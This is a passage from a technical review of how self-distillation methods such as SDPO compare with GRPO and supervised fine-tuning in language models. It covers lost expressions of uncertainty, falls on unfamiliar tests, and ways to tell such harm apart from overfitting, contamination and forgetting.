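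Qi and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma on its own answers to a broad collection of mathematics and science questions. Its score on the logic puzzles, which were now unfamiliar, rose from 31.0 to 33.2 percent. A Qwen model trained the same way went from 18.1 to 17.6 percent, which is within the variation between repeated tests. Neither result suggests a hidden loss. However, pass@32 stayed about the same, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that self-training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable.

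Choosing the generated data carefully may help too. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that looks for a model's failures and selects examples near the limit of its ability. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on mathematics improved on two harder sets of competition problems it had not seen.

These positive results do not resolve the question about SFT, because Qi and colleagues used only DPO, which had also raised Mistral's overall score on algebra. The experiment by Rath and colleagues is more relevant because it included SFT on the model's own correct answers. On the hardest two levels of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model trained this way scored 3 to 3.5 points below the starting model for k up to 4. GRPO on the same GSM8K problems made no significant difference there.

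SFT also lowered the GSM8K score by 1 to 2 points, so the familiar score did not hold steady while performance on hard problems fell. The result is also evidence against falling variety as the cause, because overall variety, as Rath and colleagues measured it, rose with SFT and fell with GRPO, though much of the rise came from additional wrong answers. SFT and GRPO both used correctness labels and the model's own answers, so those two features alone cannot explain the loss on hard problems. SFT differed from GRPO in several ways, including training on the shortest correct answer and not using incorrect attempts, and the experiment does not show which differences mattered.

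## Self-distillation in mathematics and a test of its cause

A model can train on its own correct answers and still learn habits that fail on new problems. Kim and colleagues compared answers that a model wrote unaided with answers it wrote with a correct solution in its prompt. With the solution available, the model wrote much shorter answers and expressed far less doubt, and training on those answers seriously harmed performance in mathematics. It is less certain that the missing doubt caused the harm.

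### How self-distillation works

In self-distillation, researchers call the model that attempts the question unaided the student, and the copy that sees a correct solution or other extra information the teacher. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. If x is the question, c the extra information and y the student's attempt, training reduces

loss = Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(· | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ).

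KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed targets, so it can't reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the solution.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO, which needs no outside solutions. The model writes several attempts at each question, and if one is correct, it goes into the teacher's prompt as a sample solution. For programming tasks, the prompt can also include error messages from a failed attempt.

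SDPO and GRPO can treat the same word in opposite ways. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. In the simple form of GRPO that Hübotter and colleagues describe, every token in a correct attempt gets a score of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the model wrote "Wait" just before noticing a mistake, that "Wait" becomes more probable along with the rest of the attempt. SDPO scores each token separately, as

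log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

If the student assigns "Wait" a probability of 0.30 and the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, assigns it 0.05, the score is about −1.8. Training then makes "Wait" less probable even though the attempt was correct. Kim and colleagues found that the divergence between teacher and student was unusually large at such words, at 1.9 times the average for one form of "Wait" and 6.8 times for one form of "Hmm".

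### Answers written with the solution in view

Kim and colleagues used 100 hard problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, solved on between one eighth and one half of its attempts. They varied the help in the prompt and counted ten words that often express uncertainty: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check".

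| Help in the prompt | Average score | Length in tokens | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Correct solution without its working | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written earlier with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Correct solution with all its working | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Uncertainty words fell from about 14 per 1,000 tokens to fewer than 5, so shorter answers alone don't explain why there were fewer of them. The model's predictions also became more certain. Their average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.385 without help to 0.218 with the full solution.

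Kim and colleagues describe the help as information about the correct response, which they write as

I(y*; c | x) = H(y* | x) − H(y* | x, c).

Here y* is an ideal correct response and H is the uncertainty about it, so the formula measures how much the extra material reduces that uncertainty. The more uncertainty the prompt removed, the shorter and more confident the answers became. This is unsurprising, since a model with the full working in its prompt can go straight to the answer. The text it writes therefore contains few examples of trying an approach, finding that it fails and starting again, which a model without the working may have to do.

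### Fine-tuning on two sets of correct answers

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on 800 correct answers it had written unaided, and separately on 800 correct answers it had written when given the full solution.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Unguided answers | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
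| Solution-guided answers | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The model being trained wrote both training sets, so the gap of 31 points on AIME 2024 cannot be explained by the data being synthetic. It came from how the model produced the answers, with or without guidance. But the unguided answers averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from losing expressions of doubt and how much from losing intermediate steps.

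This experiment also did not test the model on unseen questions from the training source, so it cannot show whether the score on familiar questions would have held. The 27-point fall on MATH-500 would have been easy to notice. Jukić and Titov's experiment, described at the start, did include such a test. Fine-tuning on similar solutions raised accuracy on held-out problems from the same collection and lowered it on other mathematics tests.

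An earlier paper from Kim's group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), reports fine-tuning models on 800 of their own correct answers, generated with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. The score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.7 to 3.3 percent for Qwen3-8B-Base. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the first model went from four correct answers to two and the second from five to one. The comparison is with the same models before fine-tuning, so some of the loss could come from fine-tuning itself.

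### SDPO compared with GRPO

In the main experiments, Kim and colleagues trained several models with SDPO or GRPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested them on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The SDPO teacher's prompt contained either the full solution or only the final write-up, without the working.

GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's score from 54.7 to 56.0 on AIME 2024 and from 89.3 to 91.1 on AMC 2023. SDPO with the full solution cut the model's original AIME score by about 40 percent and its original AMC score by about 15 percent. Qwen3-8B lost about 12 percent on AIME in thinking mode, where it writes long working before answering. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost about 46 percent.

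One AIME problem shows how a model can go wrong when it doesn't check its answer. The problem asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The first condition forces the two digits in each column to add up to 9, so the top row determines the bottom one. The second then requires the digits in the top row to add up to 8, which leaves 45 possibilities. The DeepSeek model trained with GRPO worked through both conditions, checked several examples and answered 45. The one trained with SDPO stopped after the first condition, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. This is only an illustration, because a single pair of answers could easily have come out differently.

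Many of these runs do not fit the pattern of a steady score on familiar questions and a lower score on unfamiliar ones, because the training score also fell. The training score in the table is the model's score on the training questions during training.

| SDPO run | Training score | Scores on new tests | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, full solution | Drops sharply, then stays below GRPO | Well below the original model | No |
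| DeepSeek, without the working | Approaches GRPO | Below the original model | Partly |
| Qwen3-8B thinking, full solution | Drops further than with GRPO | Below the original model | No |
| Qwen3-8B thinking, without the working | Similar to GRPO | AIME falls steadily as training continues | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B not thinking, all questions | Rises much more slowly than with GRPO | AIME from 25 to 23, AMC from 67 to 73 | No |
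| Qwen3-8B not thinking, 1 to 128 questions | Rises quickly | AIME and MATH-500 below the original model | Yes, on training questions |

The best match is Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, with a teacher that had only the final write-up. A developer watching only the training score would have seen little difference between SDPO and GRPO. That score includes questions the model has practised on, so it is not quite an in-distribution (ID) test. But training drew 25,600 questions from a pool of about 14,000, so most came up only once or twice, and memorising them would not have helped much.

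Kim and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SDPO than for GRPO, which weakens the comparison. When they lowered SDPO's rate to match, the damage came more slowly, but the model ended up reasoning the same way as it had at the higher rate.

Other versions of the method can do much less damage. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models on the same mathematics problems for 50 steps with either self-distillation or GRPO, then tested them on recent competitions. Self-distillation lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 64.1 to 60.8, while GRPO lowered it to 63.4. Self-distillation raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 34.0 to 38.0, slightly more than GRPO did. For the larger model, self-distillation took about 2 hours of GPU time and GRPO took 280, which helps explain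 the method's appeal to developers.

### Penalising uncertainty words

Fewer expressions of uncertainty might be a side effect of the damage instead of its cause. To test this, Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO but penalised the ten uncertainty words. If an attempt had a score of A, each of these words in it received

min(A, −0.5).

In the example with two correct attempts out of eight, a "Wait" in a correct attempt would get −0.5 instead of 0.75, so training would discourage it even when it had helped. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though less than with SDPO. The model was not shown a solution during this training, so copying the style of answers written with a solution in view cannot explain the fall.

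This is the best evidence that suppressing expressions of uncertainty can itself do harm, but it does not show how much of SDPO's damage arises this way. The penalty also applies to correct attempts, so it works against the reward for solving the problem, and words like "check" and "likely" have other uses. A run that penalised ten neutral words of similar frequency would help show how much of the loss came simply from penalising common words.

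Kim and colleagues suggest that the loss was smaller than SDPO's because their list misses other ways of expressing doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure". When they had GPT-5.4 count all expressions of doubt, it found an average of 21.4 per answer before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO. SDPO therefore removed a wider range of expressions than the ten words on the list.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) supports a similar explanation. It reports that self-distillation with the full solution in view made five thinking models worse, particularly when they could write long answers. It attributes this to "fork suppression", in which training weakens the model's deliberation at points where its reasoning could take a different path.

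In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy often fell while answers grew longer, so the damage does not depend on shorter answers. Olmo-3-7B-Think's score fell from 63.5 to 58.8 after self-distillation with the full solution, while its average answer grew from 18,700 to 21,700 tokens. Answers can also grow longer while expressing less doubt. With thinking mode off, answers from three Qwen3 models more than doubled in length on average, yet the share of Qwen3-4B's answers containing "wait" fell from 32 to 18 percent. Average accuracy across the three models barely changed. Answer length is therefore not a reliable sign of lost doubt, and accuracy does not always fall much when doubt does.

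### When shorter reasoning helps

Hübotter and colleagues regard many of these expressions as filler. On one chemistry question, a Qwen3-8B model trained with GRPO wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times. It repeated the same calculation four times and chose the wrong option. The model trained with SDPO chose the right one in 764 tokens. On held-out chemistry questions, SDPO reached 80.9 percent after five hours of training, and GRPO reached 74.5 percent. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the gap was larger, and SDPO's answers were up to 11 times shorter.

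They also found no broad damage after training on programming. On three tests of following instructions, open-ended requests and general knowledge, the original model averaged 43.5, the SDPO model 42.4 and the GRPO model 41.8. These tests differ from the training questions, so the results are evidence against the idea that SDPO always harms unfamiliar skills. In science, though, Adhinarta and colleagues later found that SDPO's gains in one subject usually came with losses in others.

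Kim and colleagues accept the gains in chemistry and attribute them to repeated question types. The 2,400 chemistry questions fall into only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the held-out questions come from the same six. A fixed routine can work well on such questions, and doubting which approach to take may rarely help. The mathematics problems cover many more types, and the competition tests add others.

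They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores while making answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shorter answers began to limit its training score relative to GRPO's.

On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, GRPO did better the more problems it trained on. SDPO lowered scores the most when it trained on the fewest problems, and even with the full set the model scored below its starting point. On AIME problems, GRPO also tended to add more expressions of uncertainty as the training set grew, while SDPO removed the most after training on the smallest sets.

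The results from the small training sets nearly match the pattern of a high familiar score and a low unfamiliar one. However, the familiar score here comes from the same questions the model trained on, often many times, so it cannot rule out ordinary overfitting. Training with GRPO on the same few questions did not cause the same loss of performance, so repetition alone does not explain the damage.

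The experiment also does not fully isolate the effect of having more types of problem. Going from 1 problem to 512 adds variety, but it also reduces how often the model repeats each one. Comparing 512 problems of one type with 512 of many types would separate the two effects.

### Attempts to prevent the loss

If a rich solution makes the teacher too confident, giving the teacher less information should help. When Kim and colleagues removed the working from the solution, cutting it to about 640 tokens, the damage was smaller, but the models still scored below their starting point on competition problems.

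Li and colleagues found that removing still more information could worsen the results. They varied the teacher's prompt for five models and limited each practice attempt to 1,024 tokens.

| Teacher's extra information | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Full solution | −1.0 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −1.0 |
| Correct final answer only | −5.0 |

Before training, giving the teacher only the answer changed its predictions much less than giving it the full solution, yet training with the answer alone led to the larger drop in performance. Whether the answer was correct also seemed to matter little. In a separate test on problems with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.0 before training, 39.9 after training with correct answers in the teacher's prompt, and 42.2 after training with wrong ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the whole prompt shapes the teacher's predictions,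 including parts unrelated to the problem. Their results don't directly contradict those of Kim and colleagues, who trained on attempts of up to 20,480 tokens and used a different loss function. But they make it hard to assume that giving the teacher more information predictably leads to a larger drop.

Kim and colleagues told the teacher to solve the problem from scratch and express as much uncertainty as possible. With the solution still in view, the model's answers under this instruction contained 31 uncertainty words on average, up from 9 but far below the 183 in unguided answers. Training with this prompt gave slightly better scores on AIME 2024 than training without it, but the model still lost much of its original ability.

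Keeping the teacher fixed limits the damage from self-distillation but doesn't prevent it. In many versions, the teacher changes along with the student. Kim and colleagues found that moving the teacher even 5 percent of the way towards the student at each step made answers shorter and scores lower. They suggest that a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher, which then makes the student more confident still. Their main experiments all used a fixed teacher, so the losses would probably have been larger with a changing one.

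In programming, Hübotter and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction. The best accuracy was 49.3 percent with a slowly updated teacher, 48.8 percent with a fixed one, and 36.1 percent with one that copied the student at every step. They measured accuracy on the problems used in training, so a slowly updated teacher may help with familiar problems and still harm performance on new ones.

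Another approach is to change which words enter the training text. In *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite correct solutions in their own words. Llama-3.2-3B's rewrites departed further from its usual wording on harder problems. Passages to which it would have assigned very low probability without the solution made up 12 percent of the text for the easiest problems and 31 percent for the hardest.

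Their method keeps the model's own wording where it can. At each step, it takes the six most likely tokens from the copy that is given the solution, and chooses the first one to which the unaided model gives a probability above 0.2. For example, if the first two are "Since" and "We", and the unaided model gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.40, the method chooses "We". If none of the six passes, it keeps the most likely one, because that token may be a necessary correction. Only rewrites that reach the correct answer enter the training set.

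With this method, Llama-3.2-3B scored 41.6 percent on MATH, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an 8 percent improvement over ordinary self-distillation. On a programming test, ordinary self-distillation lowered Llama's score and the new method raised it. But Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on different questions from the same collections, so the gains are on familiar kinds of question. In the on-policy self-distillation that Li and colleagues studied, several other rules for choosing which tokens to train on gave no consistent benefit across models.

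*On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) describes a contrastive method that improved a model already in thinking mode while its answers grew only gradually. Ordinary self-distillation made the answers shorter. Training the model only to move away from a teacher helped briefly, but after about 12 steps the answers became so long that they were cut off, and performance collapsed. The experiment used anagram puzzles in four ranges of difficulty, so it does not show whether the method protects performance on other kinds of problem.

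## Telling the effect from ordinary overfitting

A model can score badly on new questions because it has overfitted, it has lost skills it used to have, or the test is misleading. Adhinarta and colleagues found two different failures with SDPO, the self-distillation method described above. In coding, their models did worse on new problems of the kind they had practised, which is ordinary overfitting. In science, the models did well on new questions in the subject they had practised but got worse at other subjects.

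### Overfitting to coding problems

The coding problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming tasks. Each task has tests that run a submitted program and check its output. Adhinarta and colleagues kept half of the problems out of training and also withheld some of the tests for the problems they trained on. The table gives the change in score after 200 training steps, in percentage points, averaged over four runs.

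| Model | SDPO, training problems, tests used in training | SDPO, training problems, withheld tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Withholding some of a problem's tests did not reveal the overfitting, because a model that has memorised a correct program will usually pass the withheld tests too. Qwen3-14B wrote fewer distinct programs per training problem after SDPO than after GRPO, which Adhinarta and colleagues read as a sign of memorisation.

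GRPO also left a large gap, raising Qwen3-8B's score on the training problems by roughly 25 points but on new problems by only 3.7. By the usual definition, both methods overfitted, but only SDPO made the model worse at new problems than it was before training.

Training length also affected Hübotter and colleagues' original comparison, which ended after about 80 steps, when SDPO was ahead on the training problems. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps on both Qwen3 models, but not on Olmo.

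### Losses in other subjects

Adhinarta and colleagues also trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of five subjects: biology, chemistry, materials science, physics and tool use (writing correct calls to software). They tested every copy on held-out questions from all five. The last column gives each copy's average change from the untrained model on the four subjects it was not trained on, with the standard deviation across four runs.

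| Trained on | Own subject | Biology | Chemistry | Materials | Physics | Tool use | Change on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 30.5 | 41.3 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 57.9 | – |
| Biology, SDPO | 52.5 | – | 36.7 | 32.6 | 37.8 | 58.9 | −12.8 ± 0.8 |
| Chemistry, SDPO | 77.7 | 27.1 | – | 36.0 | 46.6 | 30.6 | −16.6 ± 4.4 |
| Materials, SDPO | 73.5 | 33.0 | 47.0 | – | 45.3 | 35.1 | −7.1 ± 4.0 |
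| Physics, SDPO | 73.1 | 33.7 | 45.2 | 47.2 | – | 12.5 | −12.5 ± 4.6 |
| Tool use, SDPO | 53.5 | 38.1 | 46.9 | 56.6 | 51.7 | – | +0.9 ± 1.8 |
| Biology, GRPO | 51.0 | – | 42.1 | 60.5 | 59.9 | 59.6 | +1.2 ± 0.9 |
| Chemistry, GRPO | 68.9 | 31.1 | – | 62.3 | 60.3 | 59.1 | +1.6 ± 0.4 |
| Materials, GRPO | 76.2 | 26.9 | 46.1 | – | 61.7 | 59.1 | +1.2 ± 0.7 |
| Physics, GRPO | 72.4 | 27.0 | 43.6 | 63.2 | – | 58.4 | +0.9 ± 0.1 |
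| Tool use, GRPO | 66.3 | 30.4 | 41.9 | 54.3 | 54.8 | – | −2.1 ± 1.2 |

On held-out questions from their own subjects, the SDPO models averaged 66.1 percent and the GRPO models 67.0. For the four sciences alone, SDPO was slightly ahead, at 69.2 against 67.1. On these in-distribution tests alone, the methods would have looked about equal. But training on any of the four sciences with SDPO lowered the model's scores in other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised them slightly. Overfitting to the training questions cannot explain this drop, because the held-out questions were new to the model too.

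Because the control is GRPO, the gap is evidence of harm from self-distillation and not from synthetic text in general.

Tool use was the exception. SDPO lowered the model's tool-use score from 57.9 to 53.5 and barely changed its science average. GRPO raised the tool-use score to 66.3 but lowered the science average by 2.1 points, a mild case of a model improving on familiar tasks while getting worse on unfamiliar ones.

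The average losses in science are too large to be explained by chance variation between runs. Even the smallest, 7.1 points, is more than three times its standard error of about 2. Some of the individual scores are much less certain. After physics training with SDPO, tool use averaged 12.5 percent across four runs, with a standard deviation of 16.6. For that average and spread, at least one run must have scored below 5 percent and another above 30. A researcher who trained only one model could have reported either a near-total collapse or a moderate loss.

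### Format errors and other explanations

Scores near zero may be due to format errors. A tool-use answer must follow a fixed structure, so a model trained to choose among four options might fail even if it understands the task as well as before. Adhinarta and colleagues don't report how many science or tool-use answers were malformed.

The average loss depends heavily on the tool-use test. Without it, the average loss in the remaining subjects is 17.5 points after biology training and 13.0 after chemistry, but only 1.9 after materials science and 1.6 after physics. Materials training still lowered the physics score by 13.9 points, and physics training lowered the materials score by 11.8, but small gains in biology and chemistry offset much of these losses in the averages.

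All the science questions have the same four-option format, so a failure to follow the tool-use format cannot explain why training on one science lowers scores in another. After biology training, the materials score fell from 59.0 to 32.6, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the tool-use score held steady. Format errors may explain part of the loss in tool use, but they are unlikely to explain the rest.

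The way a model answers can still change its score a great deal. Adhinarta and colleagues tested on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a related method in which the teacher normally sees a reference solution. They trained Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off and varied the teacher's mode and the solution it saw. Before training, the model averaged 19.3 percent on three math competitions with thinking off and 63.1 percent with thinking on.

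| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Score after training, teacher thinking | Score after training, teacher not thinking |
|---|---|---|
| For the same problem | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| For a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |
| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |

With a thinking teacher, the model learned to reason at length even when thinking mode was off. When the teacher had the correct solution, about 31 percent of the trained model's answers contained a stray end-of-thinking marker. The gains came mostly from the model using an existing ability in a new setting. The opposite change, towards too little reasoning, might explain some of the losses in science, but Adhinarta and colleagues did not test this.

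The learning rate is another possible cause. In science and tool use, SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, because GRPO was unstable at the higher rate. Kim and colleagues found that a lower rate delayed the damage from SDPO in mathematics but did not prevent it. Nobody has repeated that check on these science questions.

#### A second comparison of SDPO and GRPO

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found a much less uniform effect. They trained one model on a mix of science questions, using an SDPO teacher that moved 5 percent of the way towards the student at each step, as in the science experiments above. The model's score on competition mathematics rose from 32.7 to 53.3, compared with 35.0 after GRPO, and its coding and tool-use scores rose too. But its score fell from 62.9 to 57.4 on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and from 76.3 to 72.3 on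 a second tool-use test.

The gains may be partly due to a difference in design, since the standard version of SDPO in these experiments trained only on what came after the model's chain of reasoning. When Wang and colleagues also trained on the reasoning, results got worse for mathematics and science but better for tool use, where the reasoning is short. The teacher also mattered, as science training with a fixed teacher lowered the GPQA score by only 1.3 points.

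Wang and colleagues suggest that SDPO does most harm on tests that differ moderately from the training questions. They measured how different each test was and found that scores mostly rose on very similar and very different tests, and fell most on those in between. A test in between may be close enough for the training to affect it but too different to benefit. They found this pattern in the same results it is meant to explain, so it needs checking on other data. If it holds, a single out-of-distribution (OOD) test from a remote field could easily miss the loss.

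### Comparing the direction of training

Adhinarta and colleagues also looked for an early sign of poor generalisation in the updates themselves. Training changes a model's weights in small steps. For any goal, the gradient is the direction of change that improves it fastest. If J is the expected score on new problems and a method takes a small step of size η in direction g, then

change in J ≈ η × (gradient of J · g).

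The product in brackets is positive when the two directions broadly agree and negative when they broadly oppose. Adhinarta and colleagues measured this agreement with cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. They used GRPO's gradient on the held-out coding problems to estimate the best direction for new problems, then compared it with each method's gradient on the training problems.

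| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 ± 0.011 | −0.167 ± 0.063 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 ± 0.042 | +0.013 ± 0.112 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 ± 0.091 | +0.062 ± 0.028 |

SDPO's gradient agreed less with the estimated best direction than GRPO's on all three models, and on Qwen3-8B it pointed partly the opposite way. It also varied far less between runs. SDPO therefore gives a consistent training signal, as its developers intended, but this consistency does not help with new problems if the signal points the wrong way.

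Gradient similarity is a weak guide to the result of training because it describes only a small first step from the starting model. Olmo lost 9.9 points on new problems although SDPO's similarity there was slightly positive. In mathematics, OPSD with a thinking teacher had a similarity of about −0.16 on Qwen3-8B, yet it raised the score with thinking off by 14 to 25 points. Adhinarta and colleagues did not compare gradients in the science experiments, so the measure does not explain the losses across subjects.

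### Five causes and how to test for them

Overfitting is one of several explanations to rule out before attributing a low score to synthetic data. Others are benchmark contamination, where a model has seen the test questions or close copies during training, and forgetting, where a model loses earlier skills while learning something new. Fine-tuning on human data also tends to make a model somewhat worse on unfamiliar questions.

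| Cause | What the scores look like | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting | High on training questions, lower on unseen ones of the same kind | Score both sets |
| Benchmark contamination | High on a published test, lower on fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty | Write new questions that the model cannot have seen |
| Forgetting of earlier skills | Lower on the OOD test than before training | Run the OOD test before and after training |
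| Usual cost of fine-tuning | Human data also raises the ID score and lowers the OOD score | Fine-tune the same starting model on human data |
| Harm from synthetic data | Level with that control on the ID test, lower on the OOD test | Compare both scores with the control over several runs |

These causes can occur together. In the invented example at the start, the whole 16-point fall in the OOD score is forgetting, but 4 of those points are the drop that fine-tuning usually causes. SDPO's losses in the science experiments also count as forgetting.

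Contamination can produce almost the same pattern. A model that has memorised a published test scores well on it and worse on anything else, and a developer may mistake that test for a fair ID test. The developer can tell the two explanations apart by testing the model on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, because a contaminated model does worse on these than on the published test, while a model with a purely OOD loss does not. GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K, provides such questions for grade-school mathematics.

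The OOD test may be contaminated instead. Stacey and colleagues warn that the commercial models they fine-tuned may already have seen some of their OOD test sets. If so, part of the models' high starting scores would reflect memorised answers, and a fall after fine-tuning could mean that the models had lost those answers rather than a general skill. A control based on the same starting model helps because it begins with the same memorised answers, but one kind of training may erase more of them than another.

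Several runs are necessary because OOD scores vary so much between them. Stacey and colleagues replaced some of GPT-4o-mini's human training examples with human examples it was less certain about, which raised its average on harder OOD tests by about 1.5 points. Five runs were too few to distinguish this gain from chance, but twenty were enough.

### Why early stopping does not help

Developers often guard against overfitting by early stopping. They score the model on a validation set at regular intervals, stop training when the score no longer improves, and keep the version that scored highest. The validation set normally comes from the same source as the training questions, so it works like an in-distribution (ID) test. If the ID score is still rising while the out-of-distribution (OOD) score falls, early stopping keeps a version that handles unfamiliar inputs worse than an earlier one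 did.

| Training steps | ID validation score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 | 60 |
| 200 | 79 | 63 |
| 300 | 82 | 61 |
| 400 | 84 | 56 |
| 500 | 85 | 50 |

Early stopping would keep the version from step 500, which scores 13 points lower on the OOD test than the version from step 200. More ID validation data would not correct this choice, because the ID score really is highest at step 500.

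Real training runs can behave this way. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), OOD accuracy peaked during supervised fine-tuning and then declined, while ID accuracy kept rising and ID test error kept falling. The paper concludes that the decline was not overfitting. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports the same pattern, with OOD accuracy peaking early, for example a fifth of the way through training. These results show that ID validation can miss a drop in OOD accuracy. They don't show that synthetic data causes one, because they concern supervised fine-tuning in general. In the science experiments, SDPO's accuracy in materials science, physics and tool use also peaked early and then fell steadily.

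Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning can recover much of the lost performance on unfamiliar inputs. But in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, it generally did not raise that performance above its earlier peak, so stopping fine-tuning at that peak would have worked about as well.

To find the peak, developers need a validation set of unfamiliar questions. They need a different set for the final OOD test, because if they pick the best of many versions by its score on one set, that score will make it look slightly better than it is. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* chose its early version by OOD accuracy, so it may somewhat overstate the height of the peak.

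### Does the ID score predict the OOD score?

Models with better ID scores usually have better OOD scores, so a low OOD score may only reflect a low ID score. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for a wide range of image-recognition models, and most fell close to a single line. This held for new versions of standard image collections, satellite pictures and wildlife photographs, and across different model designs, training-set sizes and lengths of training. The relationship was weaker for some artificially distorted images and for a collection of tissue samples.

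Such a line makes it possible to ask whether a model's OOD score is lower than its ID score predicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) fitted a curve to ordinary models and defined effective robustness as the distance above or below it:

effective robustness = actual OOD score − OOD score predicted from the ID score.

For a small invented example, suppose that ordinary models follow the line

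predicted OOD score = 1.2 × ID score − 32.

| Model | Training score | ID score | OOD score | Predicted OOD score | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 88 | 85 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Overfitted | 99 | 75 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Trained on synthetic data | 88 | 85 | 58 | 70 | −12 |
| Stronger model | 93 | 90 | 72 | 76 | −4 |

The overfitted model and the model trained on synthetic data have the same out-of-distribution (OOD) score. The overfitted model's OOD score is about what its in-distribution (ID) score predicts, so the ID test already shows its problem. The model trained on synthetic data scores 12 points lower on the OOD test than its ID score predicts, and the ID test alone would not reveal that gap.

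Training can improve a model's OOD accuracy and still leave its effective robustness negative. The stronger model falls 4 points below its predicted OOD accuracy but still beats the control by 2. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy an intervention produces. A developer choosing between the two models should prefer the stronger one if these two tests cover what matters.

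Choosing suitable models for the line is harder with language models. Stacey and colleagues trained DeBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, on the natural language inference collection SNLI. It scored 93.1 on new SNLI questions and 48.4 on the harder OOD tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 92.6 and 65.9 after training on less than 2 percent as much data. Because the OOD scores differ by 17.5 points at almost the same ID score, a line fitted to both kinds of model would predict OOD scores poorly. Fine-tuning one starting model on different amounts of human data would give a better line.

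Even then, OOD accuracy may not rise with ID accuracy. In the supervised fine-tuning runs described above, ID accuracy rose while OOD accuracy fell, so later versions moved further below any upward-sloping line. The line is still a useful baseline for how ordinary models behave.

### Distance from the starting model

One explanation for forgetting makes no distinction between human and synthetic text. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that a model forgets more the further its answers move from those of the starting model. They measure the distance on questions from the new task, as

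average over questions x of KL( starting model(· | x) ‖ fine-tuned model(· | x) ).

Self-distillation also uses KL divergence to compare student and teacher. Measuring it requires no questions from the tasks the model might forget.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or GRPO. The chemistry and tool-use questions came from the same two collections Adhinarta and colleagues used. Shenfeld's team trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at similar scores on the new task. On six tests of other skills, including general knowledge and programming, the models trained with GRPO lost almost nothing, while those trained with SFT lost more as they improved on the new task.

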